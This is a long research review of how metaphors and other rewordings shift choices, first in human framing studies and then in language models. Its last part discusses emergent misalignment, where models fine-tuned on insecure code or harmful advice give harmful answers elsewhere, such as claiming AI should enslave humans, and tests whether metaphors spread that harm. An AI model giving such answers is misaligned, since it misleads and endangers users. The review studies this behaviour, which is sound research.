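Both versions of the abstract in this experiment presented the same work. Participants gave four ratings, which covered how credible and urgent the work seemed and how much they supported it. None of the ratings measures which solution people prefer, and most other experiments on war metaphors have the same limit. For example, someone who finds an abstract about "combating" an invasive plant less credible may want the plant eradicated, contained or left alone.

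## How large metaphor effects are across human studies

Most experiments on metaphor frames have been too small to measure a shift of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, giving more weight to more precise studies. It also estimates how much the effect varies from study to study.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political texts, with 34,783 participants in total. Its averages mix war metaphors with metaphors from sport, nature and other domains.

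Every study compared a text that used a metaphor with one that did not, and measured what readers believed, favoured or intended to do. The participants were healthy adults reading in their native language. The studies appeared between 2000 and 2017, some as dissertations or conference papers.

The average covers only experiments that included a non-metaphorical text. It therefore leaves out the best-known positive result, the 2011 crime experiments, which compared "beast" with "virus". The failed replication by Steen and colleagues is included because some participants in its four experiments read "Crime is a problem". This makes little difference to the average, since those four experiments had 1,790 participants, about 5% of the total.

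### Metaphorical words and metaphorical concepts

In 55 of the studies, researchers changed metaphorical expressions in a text. Willem Joris, for example, described the euro crisis either literally or as a war, with phrases such as "under fire" and "losing ground", and measured support for the European Union.

In the other 36, the whole text was built around an idea that Brugman and colleagues classified as metaphorical, whether or not its words were metaphors. For example, a "strategy frame" treats an election as a military contest by reporting how the candidates are trying to win. A "conflict frame" presents a political disagreement as a fight between groups.

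Across all 91 studies, the average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). It was 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) for metaphorical words and 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) for metaphorical concepts. A positive number means that readers moved in the direction the metaphor implied. Brugman and colleagues inferred that direction from the original researchers' descriptions and hypotheses, so the average will be too low if those researchers misjudged what a metaphor implied.

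Brugman and colleagues suggest that metaphorical concepts had the larger effect because the metaphor shaped the whole text instead of a few phrases. But an article about who is winning an election also contains different information from one about the candidates' policies, and readers may have responded to that information whether or not they reasoned metaphorically. The classification was also loose because it depended on the frame's name. A "view frame" counted as metaphorical because "view" can also mean looking at a landscape.

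The figure for words is therefore the better comparison for a test in which two briefings give the same facts but only one says drugs have "invaded" the city.

The effect also depended on what the researchers measured. Metaphorical words changed beliefs, such as how threatening a problem seemed, by a *d* of 0.27 (0.06 to 0.48). They changed attitudes, which include policy preferences, by only 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06). The experiments on war metaphors also give more evidence of changes in urgency or perceived difficulty than in the solutions people chose. However, the figure for beliefs comes from just 16 studies and is very imprecise.

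### Variation and publication bias

About 69% of the variation among the 91 results was beyond what chance would produce, but this percentage does not show how far apart the effects were. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed the same studies and calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall.

The average effect was a correlation (*r*) of 0.07, with a prediction interval from −0.12 to 0.25. When effects are small, *r* is about half as large as *d*. A metaphor that persuades people on average can therefore have no effect in a particular text, or push readers the other way. The interval covers words and concepts together, so it is probably wider than it would be for words alone.

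O'Keefe and Hoeken also compared metaphor with 29 other choices a writer can make. Telling a story instead of presenting information in another form had about the same average effect as metaphor (0.07). Using strong arguments instead of weak ones had a larger effect (0.19), as did giving more evidence instead of less (0.23).

Publication bias arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to appear in print. Brugman and colleagues found several signs of it:

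- Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, according to two statistical tests.
- Studies in journals had an average *d* of 0.13, compared with 0.05 for those published elsewhere, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).
- Effects may have shrunk slightly over the years (*p* = 0.09).

Two other checks were more reassuring. A method called trim and fill estimated that only one result was missing and left the average at 0.11. The distribution of *p*-values gave no sign that researchers had reworked their data until they found an effect.

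Studies of metaphorical concepts found larger effects, but they also had slightly more participants on average (407, compared with 366), so they do not explain why small studies reported larger effects. Trim and fill can also miss bias when results vary as much as these do. The true average is probably somewhat below 0.11. Brugman and colleagues ran these checks on all 91 studies together, so it is unclear how much bias affects the 0.04 figure for words, which is already close to zero.

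### Earlier averages and stronger claims

Two other meta-analyses covered subjects beyond politics. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor* (Sopory and Dillard, 2002) found an average correlation of 0.07 between reading a metaphorical text and changing one's attitude. Flusberg and colleagues report that Van Stee (2018) found a correlation of 0.09 in studies from 2001 to 2015. These correlations correspond to a *d* of about 0.14 and 0.18, well above the 0.04 for metaphorical words in politics. One possible reason for the difference is that people have firmer opinions about politics than about many other subjects. Brugman and colleagues suggest another, that political language already contains so many metaphors that one more has little effect.

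Sopory and Dillard also report a much larger correlation, 0.42, under the best conditions, which were a single new metaphor about a familiar subject, early in the text. In a choice between two equally popular policies, a correlation of 0.42 would mean a gap of 42 percentage points. The one-word crime experiments come close to these conditions, but their largest gap was 22 points, even though they compared two metaphors with each other. Sopory and Dillard had tested seven possible influences on the effect, and the most favourable combination from such a search will usually overstate the true effect.

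Claims about political metaphor are often stronger than any of these averages. In *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, Boeynaems and colleagues (2017) reviewed 109 studies to find out why. Critical discourse analysts, who study the language of real speeches and news reports, typically reported strong effects in the direction of the metaphor. Researchers who measured people's responses found weaker and less consistent effects.

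The two groups studied different metaphors. Those in the discourse analyses were more negative and extreme, and more often came from real politics. The groups also used different standards of evidence. *Figurative Framing in Political Discourse* (Boeynaems, 2019) gives the coding rules, which let a discourse analysis count as reporting an effect without measuring any change in opinion. One such study concluded that comparing Barack Obama to celebrities like Britney Spears and Paris Hilton had created momentum for the Republicans. It included no voters who hadn't heard the comparison, so it could not separate the metaphor's influence from that of the rest of the campaign.

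Discourse analyses therefore cannot measure the size of the effect. But they do support the fair objection that most of the experiments measure only the effect of reading a mild metaphor once, while a politician can repeat a harsh one for years.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

According to Flusberg and colleagues, a metaphor works best when people know the source domain well and can easily see how it applies to the issue. In one experiment, students heard either strong or weak arguments for a compulsory final-year thesis. When the message contained a sports metaphor, argument strength made a difference only for students who liked sports.

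Strong existing opinions tend to weaken the effect of metaphors, and reading in a second language may weaken it too. In a study of Indian participants who read in English, metaphors influenced those who spoke English with friends and family, but not those who used it mainly at school or work.

Researchers disagree about whether extending a metaphor makes it more effective. Sopory and Dillard found the largest effects for a single metaphor that the writer did not extend, whereas Flusberg and colleagues recommend extending the metaphor through the text and into the answer options. They may disagree because they relied on different comparisons. Sopory and Dillard compared metaphor with literal language, while the main evidence for extension comes from experiments that compared two metaphors and repeated their vocabulary in the options.

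Novelty also helps less than the figure of 0.42 suggests. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) reports three experiments with 1,240 Americans in total. Participants read an opinion piece about an international policy, written with new metaphors, familiar metaphors or literal language. In the first experiment, the piece was an argument for United Nations intervention in an invented war that could "trap" or "entangle" the region. These metaphors described war in terms of something else, so they were not conflict metaphors.

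In a study by Ahrens and colleagues, agreement with the policy intervention averaged 5.36 out of 7 after new metaphors, 5.65 after familiar ones and 5.27 after literal language. They found that new metaphors helped indirectly, by improving readers' opinion of the text, which was associated with more support for the policy. This indirect effect is weak evidence of persuasion, because people who already liked the policy may have rated the text more favourably.

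Favourable conditions have made only a modest difference across many kinds of message. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for the condition under which each message choice worked best. For the 15 choices with enough data, the median increase in the correlation was 0.06.

### The human benchmark in percentage points

To compare these results with a model's recommendations, suppose people must choose between police raids and drug treatment. Score raids as 1 and treatment as 0. If a proportion *p* of people choose raids, the standard deviation of the scores is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Since *d* is measured in standard deviations:

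gap = *d* × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

When opinion is evenly split, the standard deviation is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so a *d* of 0.04 is a gap of 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. For example, 51% might choose raids after the metaphor and 49% after the neutral control. If only about 10% of people favour raids, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the gap falls to 1.2 points.

A correlation is easier to convert into percentage points. For two equal groups and two options, *r* equals Cohen's *w*, so when choices split almost evenly, a correlation of 0.07 means that the shares of each group choosing a given option differ by about 7 percentage points.

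| Average | Effect size (95% interval) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphorical words (Brugman and colleagues) | *d* = 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 2 (0.5 to 3.5) |
| Metaphorical words, attitudes only | *d* = 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | 1.5 (0 to 3) |
| Metaphorical words, security and justice | *d* = 0.07 (0.00 to 0.13) | 3.5 (0 to 6.5) |
| Metaphorical concepts | *d* = 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 11 (7.5 to 14.5) |
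| Words and concepts together | *d* = 0.11 (0.07 to 0.14) | 5.5 (3.5 to 7) |
| Various subjects (Sopory and Dillard) | *r* = 0.07 | 7 |
| Various subjects (Van Stee) | *r* = 0.09 | 9 |

The conversion assumes that a metaphor shifts choices by as many standard deviations as it shifts ratings on a scale. If people instead choose raids whenever their support for them passes a certain level, the gaps would be about a fifth smaller.

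A defensible range for the effect of one metaphor, compared with a neutral control, is **0 to 7 percentage points, with about 2 as the best estimate**. The best estimate comes from studies of metaphorical words in political texts, which match the question most closely. The top of the range allows for Sopory and Dillard's higher average and for the uncertainty about security and justice. Van Stee's average is higher still, but covers many subjects besides politics.

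This range is for the average effect over many metaphors and issues. For a single text, O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction interval runs from 12 points against the metaphor to 25 points in its favour. So a model that shifts by 15 points on one question is not necessarily more suggestible than people, but an average shift of 15 points over many questions would be well above the human benchmark.

Two metaphors can differ from each other by more than either differs from a neutral control, because each may move readers in a different direction. In experiments on several issues by Thibodeau, Flusberg and their colleagues, responses to the two metaphors differed by roughly 3 to 8 points when the options were in plain language and by 10 to 13 when the options repeated the metaphor. These are the figures to use when comparing a model's answers to a prompt about an "invasion" with its answers to one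 about an "epidemic".

An experiment would need about 9,800 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 points. The largest of the crime experiments had 1,026 readers in total.

### How far the range applies to conflict metaphors

Brugman and colleagues grouped studies by political topic rather than by source domain, so they give no separate average for conflict metaphors. The nearest category is security and justice, where the *d* for metaphorical words was 0.07. But that category includes studies of subjects such as abortion and the death penalty, regardless of which metaphor the text used. Its effect also did not differ reliably from that for other topics, where *d* was 0.02.

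Several of the most direct experiments on war metaphors were published after 2017, too late for the meta-analysis. The Italian experiment on COVID-19 found an effect of *d* = 0.15, which converts to between 7 and 8 points in favour of the warlike options, but the result is compatible with anything from about 6 points against them to about 21 points in their favour.

The range of 0 to 7 points is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for the effect of conflict metaphors, not a measurement of it. Conflict metaphors could have a smaller effect than average because phrases like "the war on drugs" are familiar, or a larger one because they arouse fear. They can also backfire. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which violent and dehumanising metaphors, such as "a plague of immigrants swarming into the country", made readers view immigration more favourably.

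## Metaphors and other rewordings in prompts to language models

A metaphorical word shifts people's policy preferences by about 2 percentage points, according to the best estimate. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for language models. One experiment gave models the metaphors from human framing studies, but its published abstract contains no numbers. Other researchers have reworded prompts without using metaphor, and in one case this shifted models' answers by more than 60 points.

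### The one direct test

In *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, Flusberg and Holmes (2024) adapted materials from a range of framing studies on people and gave them to models that were then state of the art. The materials included lexical framing (word choice), figurative framing (metaphor) and grammatical framing (sentence structure). As an example of grammatical framing, the two psychologists had previously studied how "Girls are as good as boys" implies to people that boys are better.

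Only some of the effects appeared in the models. The abstract does not identify the models, the metaphors or which effects replicated. Holmes lists the study in his CV as a poster with two student co-authors, presented in Rotterdam in July 2024. The *Publications* list of his laboratory, Thought Lab, includes papers from 2026 but no full version of this study.

The result is therefore compatible with almost any answer about conflict metaphors. The metaphors may all have failed, and any that succeeded may have come from source domains other than war or predators.

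It is also unclear what result from a language model would count as replicating the beast and virus effect, because experiments on people have had conflicting results. A model that gave the same advice whether crime was described as a beast or a virus would contradict the 2011 experiments but match the failed replication by Steen and colleagues.

Developers have since replaced the models of mid-2024 several times, so even a detailed result would now be mainly of historical interest. There appears to be no later published test of the beast and virus texts on newer models, or of war metaphors in a prompt that asks for a solution. The beast and virus diagram by Hu and colleagues is only an illustration. Simulations in which models command armies don't test metaphors, because the fighting in them is literal. A new test would need new texts, because naming a classic experiment in the prompt can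 change a model's result on a framing test, as *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports for one model.

### Telling a model to reason through a metaphor

Models can work with a metaphor when asked to. Kramer (2025), in *Conceptual Metaphor Theory as a Prompting Paradigm for Large Language Models*, turned Lakoff and Johnson's theory into a system prompt, an instruction that a model receives before every task. The prompt instructs the model to understand an abstract concept by mapping a familiar source domain onto it, and gives three worked examples, including "time is money".

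Kramer tested the instruction on four small models (Llama 3.2, Phi-3, Gemma 2 and Mistral), each with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The benchmark has 100 tasks in four groups.

| Group | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphor identification | Explain the metaphor in a sentence | A plan for an industry that "took root" |
| Specialist reasoning | Explain a technical concept through a new metaphor | The immune system |
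| Teaching | Explain a concept to non-experts | Inflation as air pumped into a balloon |
| Reading comprehension | Interpret a metaphorical passage | The economy as "a house of cards" |

A larger model, Llama 3.3, compared each answer with one the small model had given without the instruction. It scored both from 1 to 5 on three criteria, including coherence and the accuracy of the mapping.

In the abstract, Kramer writes that the instruction improved results on all tasks. The conclusion gives a more mixed account, in which Llama 3.2 gained the most, Gemma 2 had inconsistent scores in reading comprehension, and Mistral gained little in metaphor identification. Yet the results section lists Mistral among the models that improved most on that task. Kramer charts the average scores but reports no test of whether the differences could be due to chance.

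The scoring also favoured the instruction to use metaphors. The judging model always received the baseline answer first and the metaphor-prompted answer second, both labelled as such, so the label or position could have biased it towards the second. Some criteria rewarded a good metaphor, which the instruction would help to produce even if it did not improve the model's reasoning.

Even with a fairer scoring procedure, Kramer's experiment would not show whether conflict metaphors change the solutions models recommend. Kramer compared answers with and without an instruction to use metaphor, but never compared two metaphors for the same problem. The scores measure how well a model explains something, not which action it recommends, such as raids or treatment. The instruction also differs from ordinary use of metaphor in a prompt, since a mayor who writes that drugs have "invaded" the city has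 not asked the model to reason from war. The benchmark's guidance on market competition even includes an instruction to go beyond "the common battlefield metaphor".

Telling a model to reason with a particular metaphor could still help set an upper limit on how much the metaphor changes its recommendations. If a model recommended the same things when told to reason about drug use as a war and as an epidemic, a single metaphorical word would be unlikely to change its recommendations.

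When no instruction points out a metaphor, a model may respond more to the metaphor's words than to its meaning. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests of whether models can tell what follows from a metaphorical sentence. In an invented example, "The senator shot down the proposal" implies that the senator rejected it. The models' success depended more on sentence length and the words the sentences shared than on whether the language was metaphorical. Smaller models scored close to chance until the researchers added a few solved examples to the prompt.

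This is some evidence that the models rely on word association rather than a transfer of structure, but it comes from comprehension tests of models from 2025 or earlier. A model that relies on shared words could still change its advice after reading about an invasion.

### One game described in two ways

The shift of more than 60 points comes from an experiment on equivalence framing. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to vote in an imaginary game with lives at stake. Anyone who picks the safe option survives, while those who pick the risky option survive only if at least half of the voters pick it too. The only reason to pick the risky option is to help save others who have picked it.

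One prompt described the game from the individual voter's point of view. It included the line "If you choose option A, you will survive" and stated that option B meant death if fewer than half of the people chose it. The other prompt described what would happen to the group, with the line "If more than 50% of people choose Option B, everyone will survive". In both prompts, A was the safe option and B the risky one.

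Each model answered each prompt 20 times, for 1,640 responses per prompt. The models chose the risky option in 4.3% of responses to the individual wording and 68.8% of responses to the collective wording. They picked neither option in about 8% of all responses, and excluding those responses widens the gap to 72 percentage points.

| Responses from | Risky option, individual wording | Risky option, collective wording | Gap in points |
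|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 models | 4.3% | 68.8% | 64.5 |
| Mistral (3 models) | 0% | 100% | 100 |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85.0% | 85.0 |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71.4% | 71.4 |
| GPT (18) | 8.9% | 71.1% | 62.2 |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 37.5% | 37.5 |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25.0% | 35.0% | 10.0 |
| Models without visible reasoning | 5.4% | 81.1% | 75.7 |
| Models with visible reasoning | 0.3% | 25.4% | 25.1 |

The row for Claude understates the change because more than a quarter of Claude's responses picked neither option. Every valid Claude answer chose safety with the individual wording and risk with the collective wording. Of the 11 model families, only DeepSeek showed no statistically significant change.

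The two prompts describe the same outcomes, except that the collective wording does not cover an exact tie. The individual wording states that the safe option guarantees survival, but the reader has to infer that a majority for the risky option would save everyone. In the collective wording, the effect of such a majority is explicit, and the reader has to infer that the safe option is always safe. A model that has to answer immediately with a single letter may simply respond to whichever fact is explicit.

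The gap was only a third as large when models reasoned visibly before answering, which fits this explanation. But Wang and Zhang sorted existing responses by whether reasoning was on rather than assigning it at random, so the models that reasoned may have differed from the rest in other ways.

The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Wang and Zhang set the models' temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.1, so 20 answers from one model to one prompt will often be nearly identical. More importantly, they tested only one pair of texts. That pair produced a very large shift, but the experiment doesn't show which difference between the texts caused it or how often other pairs would do the same.

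Wang and Zhang did not give the prompts to people, but research on people gives a good reason not to expect a similar number for conflict metaphors. In the disease problem, the wording moved people's choices by 50 points, about 25 times the best estimate for a metaphorical word in a political text. Anyone who predicted the effect of metaphor on people from the disease problem alone would have badly overestimated it, and could make the same mistake about models.

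### Reviews with a silver lining

Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky (2025), in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, compared models with people directly by giving both the same texts. They took 1,000 statements from Amazon reviews, each clearly positive or clearly negative, and had GPT-4 add a clause with the opposite sentiment to each. In the example they gave GPT-4, a student who has failed a maths test then calls the failure an opportunity to learn. Human annotators and eleven models judged whether each expanded statement was positive or negative.

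The models tended to change their judgement on the same statements as people did. Of the eleven models, GPT-3.5 had the lowest correlation with people, at 0.52, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5-mini. Adding a positive remark to a bad experience changed more judgements than adding a complaint to a good one, for people and for every model except GPT-4o.

These changes mostly show that the models interpreted the text well. A statement that ends with a consolation is less negative than one without it, because the added clause gives new information about how the writer feels. The metaphor in "Drugs have invaded the city," by contrast, adds no figures about overdose deaths. The models were also asked to label a text, not to recommend anything, and Lior and colleagues warn that framing may have different effects in decision-making.

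Their checks on the wording are more useful for studying metaphor. When the researchers paraphrased a statement without changing its facts, the models kept their original judgement in only a little over 70% of cases and otherwise moved to neutral or the opposite side. When they replaced the added clause with a different one that pointed the same way, about 55% of individual judgements changed, though the overall trend stayed the same.

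A model that recommends police raids after reading one briefing with an invasion metaphor, and treatment after reading the neutral version, may therefore just be reacting to a change of words. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) separates this general instability from a framing effect, which pushes answers in a particular direction. It reports directional errors in arithmetic problems when the phrasing of a comparison changes. Advice about drugs, unlike arithmetic, usually has no agreed correct answer, so a researcher has to compare many pairs of texts and look for a shift towards the solution that fits the metaphor.

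Lior and colleagues also examined cases in which all the annotators disagreed with GPT-5-mini. People labeled "I love it! But it's too expensive" positive, while the model labeled it negative. The researchers suggest the model may give too much weight to what follows a word like "but". In the crime experiments, a metaphor in the last sentence had no effect on people. A model that overweights later text could respond more strongly to a late metaphor than people do. However, the model made the opposite error with some statements about severe suffering, basing its label on the negative opening when people based theirs on the hopeful ending.

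### Dilemmas with an added reason

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, measured choices between two actions, which are closer to policy recommendations than sentiment labels are. They began with 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule might do some good, such as killing the leader of a gang to free its hostages. They then added up to three kinds of context to each:

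- **Consequences.** The text spells out the benefit of breaking the rule, for example "to prevent greater loss of life".
- **Emotion.** The text describes the suffering vividly, with phrases such as "terrified screams".
- **Relationship.** The people in danger are the reader's family instead of strangers.

The researchers gave each version to 22 models 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options. This averages out much of the instability that Lior and colleagues found. All three kinds of context made nearly every model more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the consequences had the largest average effect.

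Without added context, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Adding context shifted models that strongly favoured the rule about as much, on average, as models that favoured it weakly. If the same is true of policy advice, a model that firmly prefers drug treatment when the prompt uses neutral language might not keep that preference when the prompt uses a conflict metaphor.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. Relationship shifted people's answers the most, by 12 points, followed by emotion (just over 10) and consequences (8). Consequences had the largest effect on most models, although a few, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, responded more to emotion and relationship.

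The evidence for a contrast between people and models is weaker than the evidence for the shifts themselves. By a rough calculation, the 4-point difference between relationship and consequences in the human survey could be due to chance. The models' averages also cover the full set of dilemmas, while the human averages cover only 20.

The researchers then checked whether the dilemmas that shifted people's judgments most also shifted the models' judgments most. They list 18 correlations in total for the best-matching model from each of six providers, ranging from −0.12 to 0.61. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only three of the 18 do. Noise in the human data may partly explain this. If the researchers divided participants evenly, at most about 33 people judged each version of a dilemma, so the human shift on any one dilemma is very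 imprecise.

One comparison suggests that a model can agree with people on the original dilemmas but not change its answers as they do when context is added. GPT-4o Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%. But when the added context concerned consequences or emotion, OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's than GPT-4o Mini's were. A researcher who finds that a model gives humanlike advice when prompted in neutral language would still have to test how it responds to a metaphor.

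Most of the added context gives a real reason to choose differently. Many people think they owe more to their family than to strangers, and a greater loss of life matters on almost any moral view. The emotional versions are most like a conflict metaphor, since both can make a problem feel more urgent. But "terrified screams" literally describes the victims' experience, while "invaded" is a metaphor when applied to drug use.

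Switching on the models' reasoning made only a marginal difference in this study, unlike in the voting game, perhaps because the tasks differ. Reasoning through the voting game can show that both prompts describe the same choice. Reasoning through the dilemmas can't show this, because it doesn't remove the family member or the greater loss of life. Reasoning could weaken the effect of a conflict metaphor by showing that both briefings give the same figures on overdose deaths, or strengthen it by building a longer argument from the idea of an invasion.

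Sauter and Schirmer were also able to raise or lower a model's sensitivity to context with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it produces an answer. A developer might try this if conflict metaphors turn out to distort policy advice, but would first need to distinguish the metaphor from context that ought to change the answer.

### Shopping cues and the neutral control

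*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer to the design of a good metaphor experiment because it includes a neutral condition. Models decided whether to choose a premium product after a cue about the purchase. Hedonic cues presented the purchase as a pleasure, and functional cues presented it as practical or routine. One pair contrasted a special treat with a normal purchase.

Every model chose the premium product more often after hedonic cues than after functional ones, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The largest effect came from cueing a treat instead of a normal purchase, which raised the rate by 248%.

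In the neutral condition, which had no cue, the models already leaned towards the premium product, and their choices were 2.8 times closer to those after hedonic cues than to those after functional cues. Functional cues therefore accounted for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two. A researcher who had compared only the two kinds of cue could easily have concluded that hedonic cues made the models favour the premium product.

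These cues are not metaphors, and they tell a model something about what the buyer wants, so choosing a better product for a special treat is reasonable. But a comparison of "invasion" with "epidemic" needs a neutral control for the same reason. If a model already recommends drug treatment after a neutral briefing, an epidemic metaphor can increase that preference only a little, and most of any gap will probably come from the invasion metaphor. If the model recommends more policing by default, the epidemic metaphor could produce most of the gap and the invasion metaphor almost none.

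## Metaphor-rich text in a model's training

Metaphors in training text could also affect a model's advice, even when the prompt contains none. Only Hu and colleagues seem to have tested this by changing how much metaphor the training text contains. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about conflict metaphors. Several other recent experiments changed the tone or framing of training text without using metaphor, and their results help in judging what effect the metaphors had in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

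### How harm spreads between subjects

The experiments build on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to behave harmfully in one subject also does so in unrelated ones. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report in *Nature* that they discovered it by fine-tuning models to write computer code with security holes. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models gave alarming answers, such as that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. According to Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, about 20% of the answers to these questions were bad, compared with none from the original model.

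*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same team's first article on the subject, reported that the harm did not spread when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on security. This framing stated the purpose plainly rather than through a metaphor.

Hu and colleagues suspected that metaphors help harm spread from one subject to another, because a metaphor connects the two. Their example is "bypass", which literally means going around a physical obstacle. A model trained on medical advice that uses the word metaphorically may learn something about getting around obstacles in general, and then apply it to a question about computer security. If they are right, war metaphors should spread harm well, since people use them for crime, disease and business.

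### Poems before harmful advice

In the first experiment, Hu and colleagues continued pre-training two open models from 2025, Qwen3-32B and the smaller DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 42,700 poems, then fine-tuned them on harmful advice that looked innocent. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the same advice without training them on the poems first.

They then tested the models on subjects outside the fine-tuning data and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. An unmodified copy of Qwen3-32B graded each answer on five levels of harm. The table gives the percentage of answers graded "Major" or "Critical", the top two levels, which the researchers counted as misaligned.

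| Model | Questions | Without poems | With poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 24.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 23.8% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 34.5% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 7.0% | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Medical | 24.4% | 33.8% |

Each test has 300 to 500 questions, so the increases in the large model are far too big to be due to chance in which questions were chosen. But the table gives only one rate for each condition and doesn't show how much that rate would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

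It is also unclear which feature of the poems caused the effect. The comparison models had no extra pre-training, so any large body of text unlike an assistant's usual answers might have had a similar effect. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) makes this a serious possibility. In that experiment, four models received continued pre-training on junk Twitter posts, while control models received the same amount of better text. The junk made the models less safe and worse at reasoning, with effect sizes above 0.3 on a measure close to Cohen's *d*. The junk posts were chosen for their popularity or poor quality, which have no obvious connection with metaphor.

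Poetry also differs from prose in rhythm, line breaks, old-fashioned vocabulary and emotional tone. To separate metaphor from these, Hu and colleagues gave the smaller model a version of the poems in which mask tokens, or blanks, replaced the metaphors. Its rate of misaligned answers to security questions was then 12.9%, between 7.0% without poems and 16.4% with the full poems. The share of the increase that disappeared with the metaphors is

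(16.4 − 12.9) / (16.4 − 7.0) = 3.5 / 9.4 ≈ 37%

The same calculation gives about 56% for medical questions. On security questions, most of the increase remained after the researchers masked the metaphors they could find.

Both percentages are very uncertain. With about 300 questions per subject, a gap of 3.5 points would arise by chance roughly one time in five, and the gap of about 5 points on medical questions is not much stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues also don't describe a version of the poems with random words masked. Masking any words leaves a model less to learn from, which alone could weaken a poem's effect. But the researchers' method missed many metaphors, which would make the true share larger.

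According to the article's text, the researchers fine-tuned both models on harmful medical advice, but according to the caption of the results table, they fine-tuned the smaller one on legal advice. The caption is probably right, because the table presents medical questions as a new subject for that model. If the text is right, the medical figure does not measure spread from one subject to another.

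Hu and colleagues infer from the table that poetry has more influence on larger models. But they trained the large model on the harmful advice for ten passes and the small one for only two, and the models come from different families. If the caption is right, they also trained the two models on different advice. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

### Masking metaphors in the harmful advice

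The second experiment has a better control. Hu and colleagues took about 19,000 harmful medical answers, found 49,772 metaphors in the data and masked them. In another copy, they masked the same number of tokens (words or word fragments) at random. They fine-tuned one model on each copy and asked both models questions about other subjects.

| Model | Questions | Random words masked | Metaphors masked |
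|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% |

In the large model, masking metaphors reduced misaligned answers by 18 points on security questions and 9 points on legal questions. With 400 questions per subject, the choice of questions probably doesn't explain either difference. The 2-point difference in the small model could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for this effect comes almost entirely from the large model.

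Hu and colleagues also report the 47.1% figure for the large model after the same amount of training on harmful advice with nothing masked. Masking random words may have happened to make no difference, which would be reassuring about the control. The same result may also have been entered in both tables by mistake. In that case, the experiment compared masked text with intact text, and damage from the blanks could explain part of the gap.

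#### What the blanks removed

The researchers used the original Qwen3-32B to find the metaphors. When they checked it against VUA20, a collection of texts with metaphors marked by human annotators, 49% of the phrases it picked were marked as metaphors (precision), and it found 45% of all the marked metaphors (recall). If it did equally well on the medical advice, about 24,000 of the 49,772 masked phrases were metaphors, and about 30,000 other metaphors stayed in the text.

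The detector was still the best of those the researchers compared, and people also disagree about what counts as a metaphor. The researchers defined metaphor very broadly. Their instructions to the model include "He attacked my argument" as an example, but also "valuable work" and "feeling really down". The effect of masking is therefore only weak evidence about metaphor frames in particular.

Masking a metaphor also removes its meaning. If an answer recommends bypassing a safety check, masking "bypassing" removes the harmful idea along with the metaphor. Random masking often removes words like "the" and "of", which hardly changes the advice. The metaphor-masked text may therefore simply have contained less harmful advice.

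Hu and colleagues considered replacing metaphors with literal wording but decided against it because a paraphrase can change the tone and other cues. This concern is reasonable, but a paraphrase would keep the harmful idea. Masking literal words that matter as much to the advice, such as "avoid" or "ignore", could also be a useful control.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before fine-tuning a model on harmful data, they measured how far each test question lay from the average training example in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average got more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that harmful behaviour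 spreads unevenly and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can help predict which questions will be affected.

Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples in a code format without changing their content. In one example, a question about musical taste and its answer, "I have a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos", became a request for a computer function that returns the same sentence. Across their models and datasets, emergent misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in the code format than in the advice format. Changing the format of training text can therefore reduce the spread of harm even when the metaphors stay the same.

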